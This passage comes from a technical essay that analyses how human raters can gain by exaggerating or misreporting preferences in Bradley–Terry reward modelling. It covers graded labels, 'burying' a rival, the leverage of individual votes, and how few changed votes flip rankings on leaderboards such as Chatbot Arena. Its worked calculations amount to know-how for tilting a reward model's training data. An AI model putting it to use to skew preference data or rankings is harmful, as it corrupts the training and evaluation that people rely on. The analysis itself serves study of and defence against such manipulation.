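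A rater can also answer consistently because they are careful. In the drift-diffusion model of decision-making, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary, then answers. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives the resulting log-odds of choosing A as $2a\,d$, where $d$ is the reward difference and $a$ is the distance to the boundary, a measure of caution. If two raters both have $d=0.42$, the one with $a=1$ chooses A 70% of the time and the one with $a=2$ chooses it 84% of the time. On the pair with $p=0.4$ and a 10% share, the cautious rater's sincere answers bring the pooled frequency to about 0.444, compared with 0.43 for the other rater's. That difference is about half of what the other rater could gain by always choosing A. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives the cautious rater more influence, even though both prefer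 A equally strongly.

The same formula changes which raters gain most from exaggerating. A rater with $d$ at stake gains $s\,d\,(1-\sigma(2ad))$. Among equally cautious raters, this gain still peaks where the log-odds are 1.28. Among raters with equal stakes, it is largest for the least cautious, whose sincere answers are close to 50/50, and it approaches $sd/2$.

Response times might distinguish a more careful rater from one with a stronger preference. In the drift-diffusion model, the rater with $a=2$ takes over three times as long on average as the one with $a=1$. A rater who matched the first rater's 84% through a stronger preference would answer slightly faster than either. But response times performed poorly as a signal of preference strength when Kaufmann and colleagues tried them on MultiPref, possibly because raters also had to answer other questions.

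The extra influence of consistent raters matters more when their views differ from those of other raters, as Ghafouri and colleagues found in a second dataset, PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The raters scored single prompts rather than choosing between responses, but a similar link between consistency and strictness in comparison data would tilt a Bradley–Terry fit toward the stricter raters even if no one misreported.

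Other versions of the model treat inconsistency as a defect in the rater. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) multiplies the reward gap by a parameter for each rater and interprets it as commitment, with zero meaning random answers. An exaggerating rater would look unusually committed. Aczel and colleagues instead estimate how often each rater guesses at random, and give more weight to choices that fit the current ranking. If a rater is estimated to guess 20% of the time, choosing a response with a 70% chance of winning gets a weight of 0.85, and choosing its rival gets 0.71. Exaggerating therefore makes raters seem more reliable if they agree with the consensus and less reliable if they dissent.

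### Graded labels

A rater who always chooses A can still overstate their preference if the interface also asks how much better A is. Many developers discard that rating, but several published methods use it.

The most direct one multiplies each comparison's loss by its grade. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) introduced this scaled loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, with weights of 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". They note that it amounts to sampling the stronger comparisons repeatedly, so "much better" counts as three votes. Developers have a reason to want this, since it raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 91.5% to 92.7%.

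Suppose "much better" counts as three votes and "slightly better" as one. The other raters on the same pair call every winner "slightly better", and the rater supplies 10 of 100 comparisons. If the rater keeps their sincere split of seven votes for A and three for B but marks the seven "much better" and the three "slightly better", A gets a weight of $36+21=57$ and B gets $54+3=57$. The pair is tied, even though the rater reported every winner sincerely. If the rater chooses A all ten times and marks each choice "much better", A gets 66 of 120 and the pooled frequency is 0.55. Tripling the weight of the rater's votes lowers the share of comparisons they need to put A ahead from 1/6 to 1/16. If "much better" counted as ten votes, a share of about 2% would be enough.

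A margin loss instead replaces $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ with $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$, so the reward gap $\Delta$ has to exceed a margin $m$ before the loss becomes small. Meta's developers used one for Llama 2. They tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better", according to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). A vote for A then pulls the gap upward with force $\sigma(m-\Delta)$, which can't exceed 1. On an evenly split pair, an ordinary vote already has a force of 1/2, so even a huge margin can only double it. If the others' votes have no margin and the rater gives A ten votes with a margin of 3, the gap moves from $-0.16$ to $+0.02$, barely enough for A to win.

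Margins have much more effect where A is already well ahead. At a gap of 2.20, a margin of 3 makes the gradient from a vote for A about seven times as large. Margins also matter when the rater supplies the pair's only label. With the ridge penalty from the earlier example ($\lambda=0.1$), a single ordinary vote gives a gap of 1.63. Tripling its weight raises the gap to 2.43, while a margin of 3 raises it to 3.58.

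A third method treats a grade as a fraction of a vote. Afsharrad and colleagues cite a version in which "significantly better" counts as 0.95 of a vote for A and 0.05 for B, while "slightly better" counts as 0.75 and 0.25. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) also uses fractional labels. With these labels, a rater who honestly calls A "slightly better" every time does no harm, because 100 such grades have the same effect as 75 plain votes for A and 25 for B. A rater can still gain by overstating, but one who supplies 10% of the comparisons and upgrades every "slightly" to "significantly" raises the pooled frequency by only two percentage points.

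Afsharrad and colleagues object that all these weights and margins are arbitrary, and propose learning the boundaries between grades from the data. In their probabilistic version, the loss for the top grade is a margin loss, $-\log\sigma(\Delta-\zeta)$, where the margin $\zeta$ is the learned boundary of that grade. Because all raters share the boundaries, a single rater who overstates their preferences in a large dataset would hardly move them and would still benefit from the top grade.

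Combining several people's grades gives some protection against overstatement. HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference both average the three closest grades and round the result. If two raters give A a 1 and the third raises their own grade from 1 to 3, the average rises to 1.67 and rounds to 2, which doubles the pair's weight in the scaled loss. If a fourth rater also gives a 1, the three closest grades are all 1 and the overstatement has no effect.

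## When voting against one's own ranking pays

With two responses, a rater cannot gain by misreporting which one they prefer. With a third, a vote on B against C also affects whether A finishes ahead of B, so a rater whose favorite is A may gain by reporting that C is better than B while believing the opposite. The impossibility result of Kleine Buening and colleagues also has an exception for two responses, which no longer applies when there are three and any of them can win.

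In what follows, the rater prefers A to B and B to C. Raters compare each of the three pairs equally often, and this rater supplies the same share $s$ of the comparisons on every pair. The sincere baseline is to name the better response every time, which leaves no room for exaggeration. (The worked examples, the small-share rule and the betting conditions are original calculations, except where a source is named.)

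### Why total win rates decide the order

Write $P_{ij}$ for the pooled frequency with which response $i$ beats response $j$, and add up each response's frequencies against the others:

$$W_i=\sum_{j\neq i}P_{ij}.$$

With three responses, this total win rate lies between 0 and 2. The Bradley–Terry fit minimizes the sum of the losses on the three pairs, and setting the derivative with respect to $r_i$ to zero gives

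$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)=W_i.$$

In other words, the fitted model predicts exactly the total that each response achieved in the data. Zermelo's original algorithm solves this equation by repeated substitution, as Fang and colleagues explain.

The fit therefore ranks the responses by total win rate. If $r_A>r_B$, A's predicted chance of beating C is higher than B's, and A's predicted chance of beating B is above one-half. The sum on the left is then larger for A than for B, so $W_A>W_B$. By the same reasoning, equal rewards imply equal totals.

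This is also how the Borda count, a voting rule, ranks candidates. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it, so three candidates get 2, 1 and 0 points. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though three of the five people rank blue first.

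Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the equivalence for any number of responses, with or without a ridge penalty. They assumed unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give every response its own score. They took from the voting literature the result that voters under the Borda count sometimes gain by misreporting, and concluded that raters have the same incentive. They did not work out when a rater would gain or how much. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) draws a similar conclusion, and adds that people who understand the rule can influence the outcome by choosing which comparisons to provide.

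Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, tried to limit what a misreporting group can achieve by requiring that a group be able to make its favorite response certain only if it makes up the whole population. They proved that reward learning without a KL penalty violates every version of this requirement. But any method that always outputs the highest-scoring response violates it even with two responses and honest raters, because a 51% majority always gets its favorite. The result therefore shows how much a majority can take, but little about the effect of flips.

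### Burying a rival

Suppose the rater supplies 10% of the comparisons on each pair, and the other raters choose A over B 45% of the time, A over C 70% of the time, and B over C 75% of the time. If the rater answers sincerely, the pooled frequencies are

$$P_{AB}=0.9(0.45)+0.1=0.505,\quad P_{AC}=0.73,\quad P_{BC}=0.775.$$

The total for A is $0.505+0.73=1.235$. For B it is $0.495+0.775=1.270$, and for C it is $0.27+0.225=0.495$. B has the highest reward.

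The rater has already given A, their favorite, every vote they can, but they can still lower B's total by falsely reporting that C is better than B. Voting theorists call this burying. The false report reduces $P_{BC}$ to 0.675, so B's total falls to 1.170 and C's rises to 0.595. A's total stays at 1.235, which is now the highest, so the rater has changed the winner by misreporting a pair that doesn't include A.

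In general, a complete flip on this pair moves $s$ from B's total to C's. If B is ahead, the flip makes A the winner when two conditions hold:

$$W_B-W_A<s\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_A-W_C>s.$$

Here B leads A by 0.035 and A leads C by 0.74, so both conditions hold by a wide margin. Flipping only some of the rater's comparisons is enough. If there are 100 comparisons per pair and the rater supplies ten, flipping four of them lowers B's total to 1.230, just below A's.

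A check for contradictory answers would not detect a rater who misreports by choosing A over B, A over C and C over B, because a sincere rater whose ranking is A, C, B would give the same answers.

Burying can sometimes help the group. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a population in which 60% of people value response A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Everyone values C at 2, while 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1. A wins 60% of its comparisons with either rival, but B beats C 90% of the time, so the win rates add up to 1.2 for A, 1.3 for B and 0.5 for C. The fit therefore ranks B first, even though a majority prefers A and A's average value is 6 against B's 2.8. If just over a sixth of A's supporters falsely reported preferring C to B, B's total would drop below 1.2 and A would rank first, more than doubling the average value of the top response.

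In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested burying on public votes from Arena, which ranks models with a Bradley–Terry fit. Their simulated manipulator votes for a target model whenever it appears and otherwise votes for the worse of the two models shown. This simple rule moved many models up the ranking. The result is good evidence that burying works on real voting data, but Fleisig and colleagues did not train a reward model, and their manipulator cares only about the target's rank. A rater who has to use the trained model may be much worse off if burying also raises weak models.

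### When the flip elects the worst response

C becomes a serious contender if the rater's share stays at 10% but the others choose A over B 40% of the time, A over C 45%, and B over C 52%.

| Others' choices (A over B, A over C, B over C) | Rater's report on B and C | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.70, 0.75 | B is better (sincere) | 1.235 | 1.270 | 0.495 | B |
| 0.45, 0.70, 0.75 | C is better (flip) | 1.235 | 1.170 | 0.595 | A |
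| 0.40, 0.45, 0.52 | B is better (sincere) | 0.965 | 1.108 | 0.927 | B |
| 0.40, 0.45, 0.52 | C is better (flip) | 0.965 | 1.008 | 1.027 | C |

In the last row, the flip gives the rater their worst response instead of their second choice. Both conditions for a successful flip fail, because B leads A by 0.143, more than the rater's share, and A leads C by only 0.038. The flip lowers B and raises C by $s$ each, which narrows the gap between them by $2s$, so C can overtake B from as much as 0.2 behind. A smaller flip wouldn't have helped, because even a complete one leaves B ahead of A.

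If the rater's favorite, A, is only narrowly ahead of C under sincere reports, the same flip can also put C first by raising C's total by $s$.

### One label per pair, or majority labels

These examples assume that many raters label each pair. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that in practice usually only one rater does. They prove that the Bradley–Terry fit then gives the highest reward to any response that wins all its comparisons. When the fit ranks responses by total win rate, this follows because no other response can match a perfect record. But each recorded label reflects one person's view, so the result doesn't guarantee that most people prefer the winner.

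It also does not prevent burying. Suppose a rater's utilities are 1 for A, $u$ for B and 0 for C. Other raters have recorded that B beats A and that A beats C, and this rater labels the pair B and C. A sincere label gives B two wins, and B's fitted reward is infinite without a ridge penalty. Reporting C over B creates a cycle in which each response has one win, so all three rewards are equal. With $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy, the model then produces each response a third of the time instead of always producing B. The rater's expected utility changes from $u$ to $(1+u)/3$, which is a gain whenever $u<1/2$.

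Xiao and colleagues also consider replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting, as many projects do. The fit then ranks responses by how many rivals they beat, known as the Copeland rule. In the first worked example, A beats B with 50.5% of the pooled votes and beats C with 73%, so A would win if everyone reported sincerely. Flipping B and C would change nothing, because B would still have a majority over C.

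### The gain when the policy mixes responses

Under a KL penalty, the trained model produces all three responses with some probability, so the rater cares how likely each one is, not only which one wins. Here are the probabilities for the example in which burying succeeds, with $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy.

| Response | Probability, sincere | Probability, after the flip |
|---|---|---|
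| A | 41.8% | 43.2% |
| B | 44.0% | 39.4% |
| C | 14.1% | 17.5% |

Most of the probability that B loses goes to C. If the rater's utilities for A, B and C are 1, $u$ and 0, the flip adds 0.013 to the rater's expected utility through A and subtracts $0.047u$ through B, so it helps only if $u$ is below about 0.28. A rater who places B halfway between A and C would lose from the flip, even though it makes A the top response.

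A general rule for small shares follows from the formula for the trained policy, $\pi_i\propto\pi_{\text{ref},i}\,e^{r_i/\beta}$. If the rewards change by small amounts $dr_i$, the probabilities change by

$$d\pi_i=\frac{\pi_i}{\beta}\Bigl(dr_i-\sum_k\pi_k\,dr_k\Bigr).$$

A response therefore gains probability only if its reward rises by more than the average. Let $\bar U=\sum_i\pi_iu_i$ be the rater's expected utility under the current policy. Multiplying each change by $u_i$ and summing gives

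$$d\bar U=\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i\pi_i(u_i-\bar U)\,dr_i.$$

The remaining step is to find how votes change the rewards. Suppose the rater moves the pooled frequency on one pair by $\varepsilon$ in favor of $i$ over $j$. This adds $\varepsilon$ to $W_i$ and takes it from $W_j$. Assume that all pairs are nearly even, so that a change of $\delta$ in any reward gap changes the predicted frequency by about $\delta/4$. If $r_i$ rises by $\delta$ and $r_j$ falls by $\delta$, the predicted total for $i$ rises by $2\delta/4$ from its comparisons with $j$ and by $\delta/4$ from those with the third response, or $3\delta/4$ altogether. The predicted total for $j$ falls by the same amount, and the third response's total stays the same. The fit therefore settles at $\delta=4\varepsilon/3$, and

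$$d\bar U=\frac{4\varepsilon}{3\beta}\Bigl[\pi_i(u_i-\bar U)-\pi_j(u_j-\bar U)\Bigr].$$

Reporting $i$ over $j$ helps the rater if

$$\pi_i(u_i-\bar U)>\pi_j(u_j-\bar U).$$

(With $n$ responses, the factor $4/3$ becomes $4/n$ and the condition stays the same.)

So a self-interested rater should rank responses by $\pi_i(u_i-\bar U)$ instead of $u_i$. This product measures how much the rater benefits from a small increase in a response's reward. It is near zero for a response the model rarely produces, however good or bad the response is, because a small change in its reward barely changes its probability.

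The two rankings always agree on the order of two responses when one is better than $\bar U$ and the other is worse, because one product is then positive and the other negative. A flip can therefore benefit the rater only when both responses are on the same side of $\bar U$. With three responses, the rater never gains by reporting C over A, which leaves only flips between A and B or between B and C.

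When B and C are both worse than the current average, a rater who prefers B to C can still gain by raising C at B's expense if B is much more common. In the worked example with $u=0.2$, the products are 0.207 for A, $-0.135$ for B and $-0.072$ for C, so the rater does better by reporting C over B. With $u=0.5$, the products are $-0.061$ for B and $-0.090$ for C, so the sincere report is better.

The threshold is $u\approx0.41$ under the rule but 0.28 when the model is refitted exactly, so the rule recommends a harmful flip to raters whose $u$ is between those values. The difference arises mainly because the pairs that include C are lopsided. Votes on lopsided pairs change the fitted rewards more, so the flip raises C's reward by more than the rule assumes.

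### Backing a second choice

The other possibility is that A and B are both better than the current average, but the model rarely produces A. Suppose the rater's utilities are 1, 0.8 and 0, and the model produces the responses with probabilities 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49. The raters' choices could leave all three rewards equal and still produce this policy if the reference policy rarely produces A. The rater's expected utility is

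$$\bar U=0.02(1)+0.49(0.8)=0.412.$$

The products are

- A: $0.02\,(1-0.412)=0.012$
- B: $0.49\,(0.8-0.412)=0.190$
- C: $0.49\,(0-0.412)=-0.202$

B's product is much larger than A's, so the rater should report that B is better than A. If a rater with a 10% share switches all their answers on that pair, the model produces B about 52.5% of the time and C about 45.9%. The probability of A falls from 2% to 1.6%. The rater's expected utility rises from 0.412 to about 0.436, because A, their favorite, becomes only slightly less likely, and B, which is nearly as good, replaces some of C, the worst response.

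A similar flip can help an annotator when the developer deploys only the top response. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, describe a voter whose favorite is too far behind to win and who therefore supports a less preferred candidate with a chance. Suppose an annotator who prefers A to B and B to C gives 10% of the answers on each pair. The other annotators choose A 20% of the time against either rival and choose B over C 40% of the time. If the annotator answers sincerely, the win rates sum to 0.56 for A, 1.18 for B and 1.26 for C. Reporting B over A raises B's total to 1.28, so B wins instead of C.

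This flip can also backfire. If A was actually slightly ahead, the rater has taken votes from their own favorite and may let B, or even C, win.

### What the rater needs to know

Conitzer and colleagues study when a misreport is safe, meaning that it never leaves the voter worse off than honesty and sometimes leaves them better off. They prove that under the Borda count, a voter who knows nothing about the other votes has no safe misreport. A voter who knows all the other votes can quickly find a profitable misreport if one exists. They also show that finding a safe misreport can be computationally intractable even when the voter is missing at most four pairwise preferences in each of the other votes. This difficulty offers little protection here, since the hard cases involve many candidates, while a rater who answers consistently on three pairs has only eight possible reports to consider.

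A rater who is willing to gamble doesn't need safety, only good odds. Suppose the developer deploys the top response and the utilities are again 1, $u$ and 0. Let $t_{AB}$ be the chance that, under sincere reports, A and B take the top two places with A ahead by less than $s$. Assume that B is equally likely to be narrowly ahead, that doubling the permitted gap doubles the chance, and that three-way near-ties are rare enough to ignore. Define $t_{AC}$ and $t_{BC}$ in the same way. Reporting C over B can then change the result in three ways:

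- B was narrowly ahead of A, and A wins. The chance is $t_{AB}$ and the rater gains $1-u$.
- B was ahead of C by less than $2s$, and C wins. The chance is $2t_{BC}$ and the rater loses $u$.
- A was narrowly ahead of C, and C wins. The chance is $t_{AC}$ and the rater loses 1.

Burying B is therefore a good bet if

$$(1-u)\,t_{AB}>2u\,t_{BC}+t_{AC}.$$

If the rater has no idea which responses are popular and treats all three chances as equal to $t$, the expected change is $-3ut$. In that case, burying makes any rater who prefers B to C, even slightly, worse off on average.

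The same reasoning for reporting B over A gives the condition

$$u\,t_{BC}>2(1-u)\,t_{AB}+t_{AC},$$

and with equal chances, this flip also loses on average, by $3(1-u)t$.

The rater thus needs to know which close race is likely, and how much likelier it must be than the others depends on $u$. For burying to pay, a close race between A and B must be 1.75 times as likely as either close race involving C if $u=0.2$, four times as likely if $u=0.5$, and 13 times as likely if $u=0.8$. A rater with $u=0.8$ is much more likely to gain from the other flip, which requires a close race between B and C to be only 1.75 times as likely as either close race involving A.

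The required knowledge about C may be particularly hard to get. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (Yoshimura, 2026) cites work by Klamler suggesting that voters may know other people's first choices better than their rankings of less preferred options. A rater might know that A and B are the most common favorites without knowing how many people rank C second. Those second places count toward C's total win rate and can determine whether burying B helps A or elects C. According to Yoshimura, Klamler also warns that small errors about other people's preferences can turn an intended gain into a loss.

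When the trained model mixes responses and the pairs are nearly even, the small-share rule depends on other raters only through the probabilities $\pi_i$. A rater could estimate these probabilities without seeing anyone else's votes by sampling answers to the same prompt from an earlier version of the model, as long as the new round of training won't change the probabilities much.

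## Which comparisons have the most influence

The examples of burying mostly assumed that raters compare every pair equally often. Few datasets look like that. Some pairs get hundreds of labels, others get one, and most pairs get none. How far a changed label moves the gap between A and B depends on which other pairs raters have compared, and how often. (The leverage formula and the comparison with an electrical circuit are standard. The worked examples and the results on pairs sampled from the model are original calculations.)

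### The effect of one changed label

Describe each response by a vector of features $\phi$ and let its reward be a weighted sum of them, $r=\theta^\top\phi$. Giving every response its own reward is the special case in which each response has one feature that no other response shares. For comparison $k$, let $x_k$ be the first response's features minus the second's, and let $y_k$ be 1 if the rater chose the first and 0 otherwise. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero gives

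$$\sum_k\sigma(x_k^\top\theta)\,x_k=\sum_k y_k\,x_k.$$

The labels appear only on the right side of the equation, in the sum of each difference times its label. So two sets of labels for the same pairs produce the same rewards if they have the same sum. When each response has its own reward, the sum records how many comparisons each response won. Suppose a rater chose A over B, B over C and C over A, and then reverses all three choices. Each response still has one win from this rater, so no reward changes.

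Changing label $k$ from 0 to 1 adds $x_k$ to the right-hand side, and $\theta$ has to move until the left-hand side has grown by the same amount. The left-hand side changes with $\theta$ at the rate

$$H=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)\,x_kx_k^\top,$$

where $p_k=\sigma(x_k^\top\theta)$ is the fitted probability that the first response wins. So $\theta$ moves by about $H^{-1}x_k$. To read off the gap between A and B, multiply by $t=\phi(A)-\phi(B)$. The leverage of the changed label on that gap is

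$$t^\top H^{-1}x_k.$$

The matrix $H$ measures how strongly the existing data constrain the rewards in each direction. Each comparison strengthens the constraint along its own $x_k$ by at most 1/4, which it reaches when the two responses are evenly matched. Because only reward gaps matter, one reward has to be fixed before $H$ has an inverse. With a single pair and $n$ comparisons, $H=nP(1-P)$ and the formula reduces to the earlier result, $1/(nP(1-P))$.

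Adding or removing a vote has a smaller effect than reversing one. Removing a vote against the first response moves the gap by $p_k$ times the leverage, and adding a vote for it moves the gap by $1-p_k$ times the leverage. Removing a vote that went against a heavy favorite therefore has almost as much effect as reversing it.

### Reading leverage as a voltage

Draw a point for every response and a line between any two that raters have compared. Statisticians call this the comparison graph. If each response has its own reward, $H$ is the graph's weighted Laplacian, a matrix that also describes electrical circuits. Its off-diagonal entry for responses $i$ and $j$ is $-c_{ij}$, where

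$$c_{ij}=m_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$$

and $m_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between them. Each diagonal entry is the sum of the $c_{ij}$ for that response. Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, treats each line as a wire with conductance $c_{ij}$, so a pair with many close comparisons conducts well and has low resistance.

If one unit of current enters the circuit at A and leaves at B, changing any label from $j$ to $i$ moves the gap between A and B by the voltage at $i$ minus the voltage at $j$. For a direct comparison of A with B, the gap moves by the full voltage drop between them, called the effective resistance.

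No other pair can have a larger voltage drop than A and B. At any response other than A and B, the current flowing in equals the current flowing out, so its voltage is a weighted average of its neighbors' voltages. The highest voltage must therefore be at A and the lowest at B. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) state this as the maximum principle in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*. A rater who changes one vote on A and B therefore moves the gap between them at least as far as by changing one vote on any other pair.

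With three evenly matched responses and 100 comparisons on each pair, every wire has conductance 25 and resistance 0.04. Current from A to B can take the direct wire, with resistance 0.04, or go through C, with resistance 0.08, so the combined resistance is $0.04\times0.08/0.12\approx0.027$. Changing a direct vote between A and B therefore moves their gap by about 0.027. Changing a vote from B to C moves it by half as much, about 0.013, because C's voltage is halfway between those of A and B. The ratio stays at one-half however many evenly matched responses raters compare equally often. In that case, a vote between two responses other than A and B has no effect on the gap between A and B, because those two other responses are at the same voltage.

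The halfway position of C comes from equal sampling. In general, with three responses, the leverage of a vote on B and C is

$$\frac{c_{AC}}{c_{AC}+c_{BC}}$$

times that of a direct vote. It approaches the full amount when raters have compared A with C often and B with C rarely.

### Chains and thinly compared pairs

Without the direct comparisons, A and B are connected only through C. The gap between A and B is then the sum of the gaps between A and C and between C and B, each estimated from its own votes. With 100 evenly split votes on each of these two pairs, changing one vote from B to C moves the gap between C and B by 0.04. The gap between A and B moves by the same amount, which is three times as much as in the triangle.

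| Comparisons (A–B, A–C, B–C) | Changed A–B vote | Changed A–C vote | Changed B–C vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 0, 100, 100 | none exist | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 10, 100, 10 | 0.210 | 0.019 | 0.190 |

*Change in the estimated gap between A and B, for evenly matched responses.*

In the last row, the ten comparisons of B with C have nearly as much leverage per vote as direct comparisons of A with B, because the A–C link is strong and the B–C link is weak. A rater who supplied three of those ten labels could change the gap between A and B by about 0.57 without comparing A with B.

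A chain can also make burying a rival less risky. Suppose A has won 60 of 100 comparisons with C, B has won 62 of 100, and nobody has compared A with B. The rewards of A and B are 0.41 and 0.49 above C's, so B is first. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C has supplied ten of the votes for B over C. If the rater reverses three of them, B falls to 0.36 above C and A takes first place. Reversing all ten lowers B to 0.08 above C. A stays 0.41 ahead of C throughout, because the reversed votes affect only the link between B and C. In the triangle, the same reversals would also have narrowed A's lead over C, and could have put C first.

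In large graphs, the effective resistance between responses A and B is often close to $1/d_A+1/d_B$, where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the numbers of comparisons that include each one. Han and colleagues prove this for well-connected graphs with at most one comparison per pair. They give every comparison a conductance of 1, so we multiply their result by 4 for evenly matched responses. If A appears in 20 comparisons and B in 200, changing a vote between A and B moves the gap between them by about 0.22. Changing a vote between A and a well-compared third response moves the gap by about 0.20, but changing a vote between B and that response moves it by only 0.02. A rater who wants A to overtake B therefore achieves much more with votes that involve A, the response with fewer comparisons.

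### Who decides which pairs appear

Most raters can't choose the pairs with the most influence. On Chatbot Arena, the platform picks the two models and the voter only responds (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Raters may still be able to skip comparisons, which raises their share of the votes on the pairs they answer.

Whoever chooses which pairs are compared can influence the ranking even if every vote is honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that Bradley–Terry rankings rely on an unbiased process for sampling comparisons. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) tested deliberate selection by adding chosen comparisons to 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, always letting the model that already ranked higher win. Nine well-chosen additions were enough to change the top model. Real votes would sometimes have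 gone to the lower-ranked model, so choosing the pairs alone would probably have had a smaller effect.

Raters who write their own prompts also control which prompts the data covers. In Community Alignment, they supplied all the data on the responses to later prompts. The choice of prompts can also affect an overall ranking. When Fleisig and colleagues added copies of real Arena votes from a language in which a particular model did well, that model's overall rank rose, even though nobody had misreported a preference.

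#### Pairs sampled from the model being trained

In reward modeling, both responses often come from the model that the developer is about to train, which is the setup in Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. If the model produces response $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, then $N$ draws of two responses include the pair $i,j$ about $2N\pi_i\pi_j$ times. (Draws that produce the same response twice tell the developer nothing.) For evenly matched responses, the conductance between them is $\tfrac12N\pi_i\pi_j$, and the circuit has a simple solution. Changing one label from $j$ to $i$

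- raises the reward of $i$ by $2/(N\pi_i)$,
- lowers the reward of $j$ by $2/(N\pi_j)$, and
- leaves every other reward where it was.

A rare response appears in few comparisons, so each vote moves its reward a long way. But a given change in reward also moves the probability of a rare response less. Suppose the same model serves as the reference policy and the rewards are close enough to equal that training changes it only a little. The average reward change, weighted by $\pi$, is then zero, and the earlier formula for $d\pi_i$ gives

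$$d\pi_i=\frac{\pi_i}{\beta}\cdot\frac{2}{N\pi_i}=\frac{2}{N\beta},\qquad d\pi_j=-\frac{2}{N\beta}.$$

Changing a vote from $j$ to $i$ moves a fixed amount of probability from response $j$ to response $i$. This changes the rater's expected utility by $2(u_i-u_j)/(N\beta)$, which is positive exactly when they prefer $i$. Under this approximation, a rater never gains by reporting the opposite of their preference, however many responses there are, but they still gain by exaggerating.

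This reverses the earlier result about backing a second choice. In that example, the model produced the rater's favorite, A, 2% of the time and B and C 49% each. Reporting B over A helped the rater because most of B's gain came from C. If the model generates the pairs instead, 1,000 pairs include only about 20 comparisons of A with B. With $\beta=1$, each flip moves 0.2 percentage points from A to B and none from C, so the rater is worse off.

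The protection depends on training in small steps. In the first example of burying, the reference policy was uniform, so sampling from it would also have made every pair equally common. The flip still helped a rater who put little value on B, because training had already cut the probability of C from 33% to 14%, so C was too common in the comparisons relative to the trained policy. The result also fails if the developer deploys only the response with the highest reward, because a vote for C over B still helps A overtake B.

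#### Repeated rounds

If a developer collects comparisons in rounds and samples each round from the latest model, early labels affect which pairs later raters see. A response with a probability of 10% appears in about 180 informative comparisons out of 1,000 draws. If misreports in the first round lower its probability to 1%, it appears in about 20. Honest raters in the second round have far fewer chances to raise it again, and under the small-change formula each of their votes still changes the probability by only $2/(N\beta)$.

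Most of the statistical theory doesn't cover this feedback. Fang and colleagues explain that the theory usually assumes the choice of pairs is independent of how good the items are, although in real networks the two may be linked.

### Votes that changed leaderboards

The best evidence on influential votes comes from leaderboards, which rank whole models with the same Bradley–Terry estimator. In their search for decisive votes, described earlier, Huang and colleagues estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the ranking. The formula in their appendix has an extra factor of $p(1-p)$, but the refitting confirms that the removals worked. Oyarhoseini and colleagues ran a similar search and also tried reversing and adding votes.

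| Dataset | Votes | Removed (Huang and colleagues) | Removed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21–22 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 | none found |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | none found |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | none found |
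| NBA games | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 | 55–77 |

*Number of votes or games that changed the top place. The last two columns come from Oyarhoseini and colleagues, who stopped at 5% of the data.*

These counts are upper limits, since either search could have missed a smaller set. On WebDev Arena, where people judge models' web applications, one search found 18 removals and the other found 179. On Vision Arena and MT-Bench, it took exactly half as many reversals as removals. The leverage formula predicts that ratio for closely matched models, because removing a vote when $p_k=1/2$ has half the effect of reversing it.

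#### Why so few votes are enough

Leading models are often almost tied. When Huang and colleagues deleted every comparison involving the second-place model on Chatbot Arena, the number of removals needed to change the leader rose from 2 to 38. It rose to 63 when they also deleted comparisons involving the third- to fifth-place models.

More data gives only limited protection against changed votes. Han and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, the variance of an estimated gap equals its effective resistance. Changing one direct vote moves the gap by the same amount. On a single evenly split pair with 100 votes, the variance is 0.04 and the standard error is 0.2, so five changed votes move the gap by one standard error. With 10,000 votes, the standard error is 0.02 and it takes 50 changed votes, which is 0.5% of the data instead of 5%. Changing a very small fraction of the votes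 can therefore reverse the order of two models that are within a standard error of each other on a large leaderboard.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tested a stricter definition of a reversal, in which the lower-ranked model's confidence interval had to lie entirely above its rival's. A reversal by this definition took 13 times as many changes on average. Removing data at random disrupts the ranking much less than targeted removal. Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, in each of 100 trials, and the same model stayed on top in 77 of them. On their other eight datasets, the leader never changed.

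#### Which votes mattered

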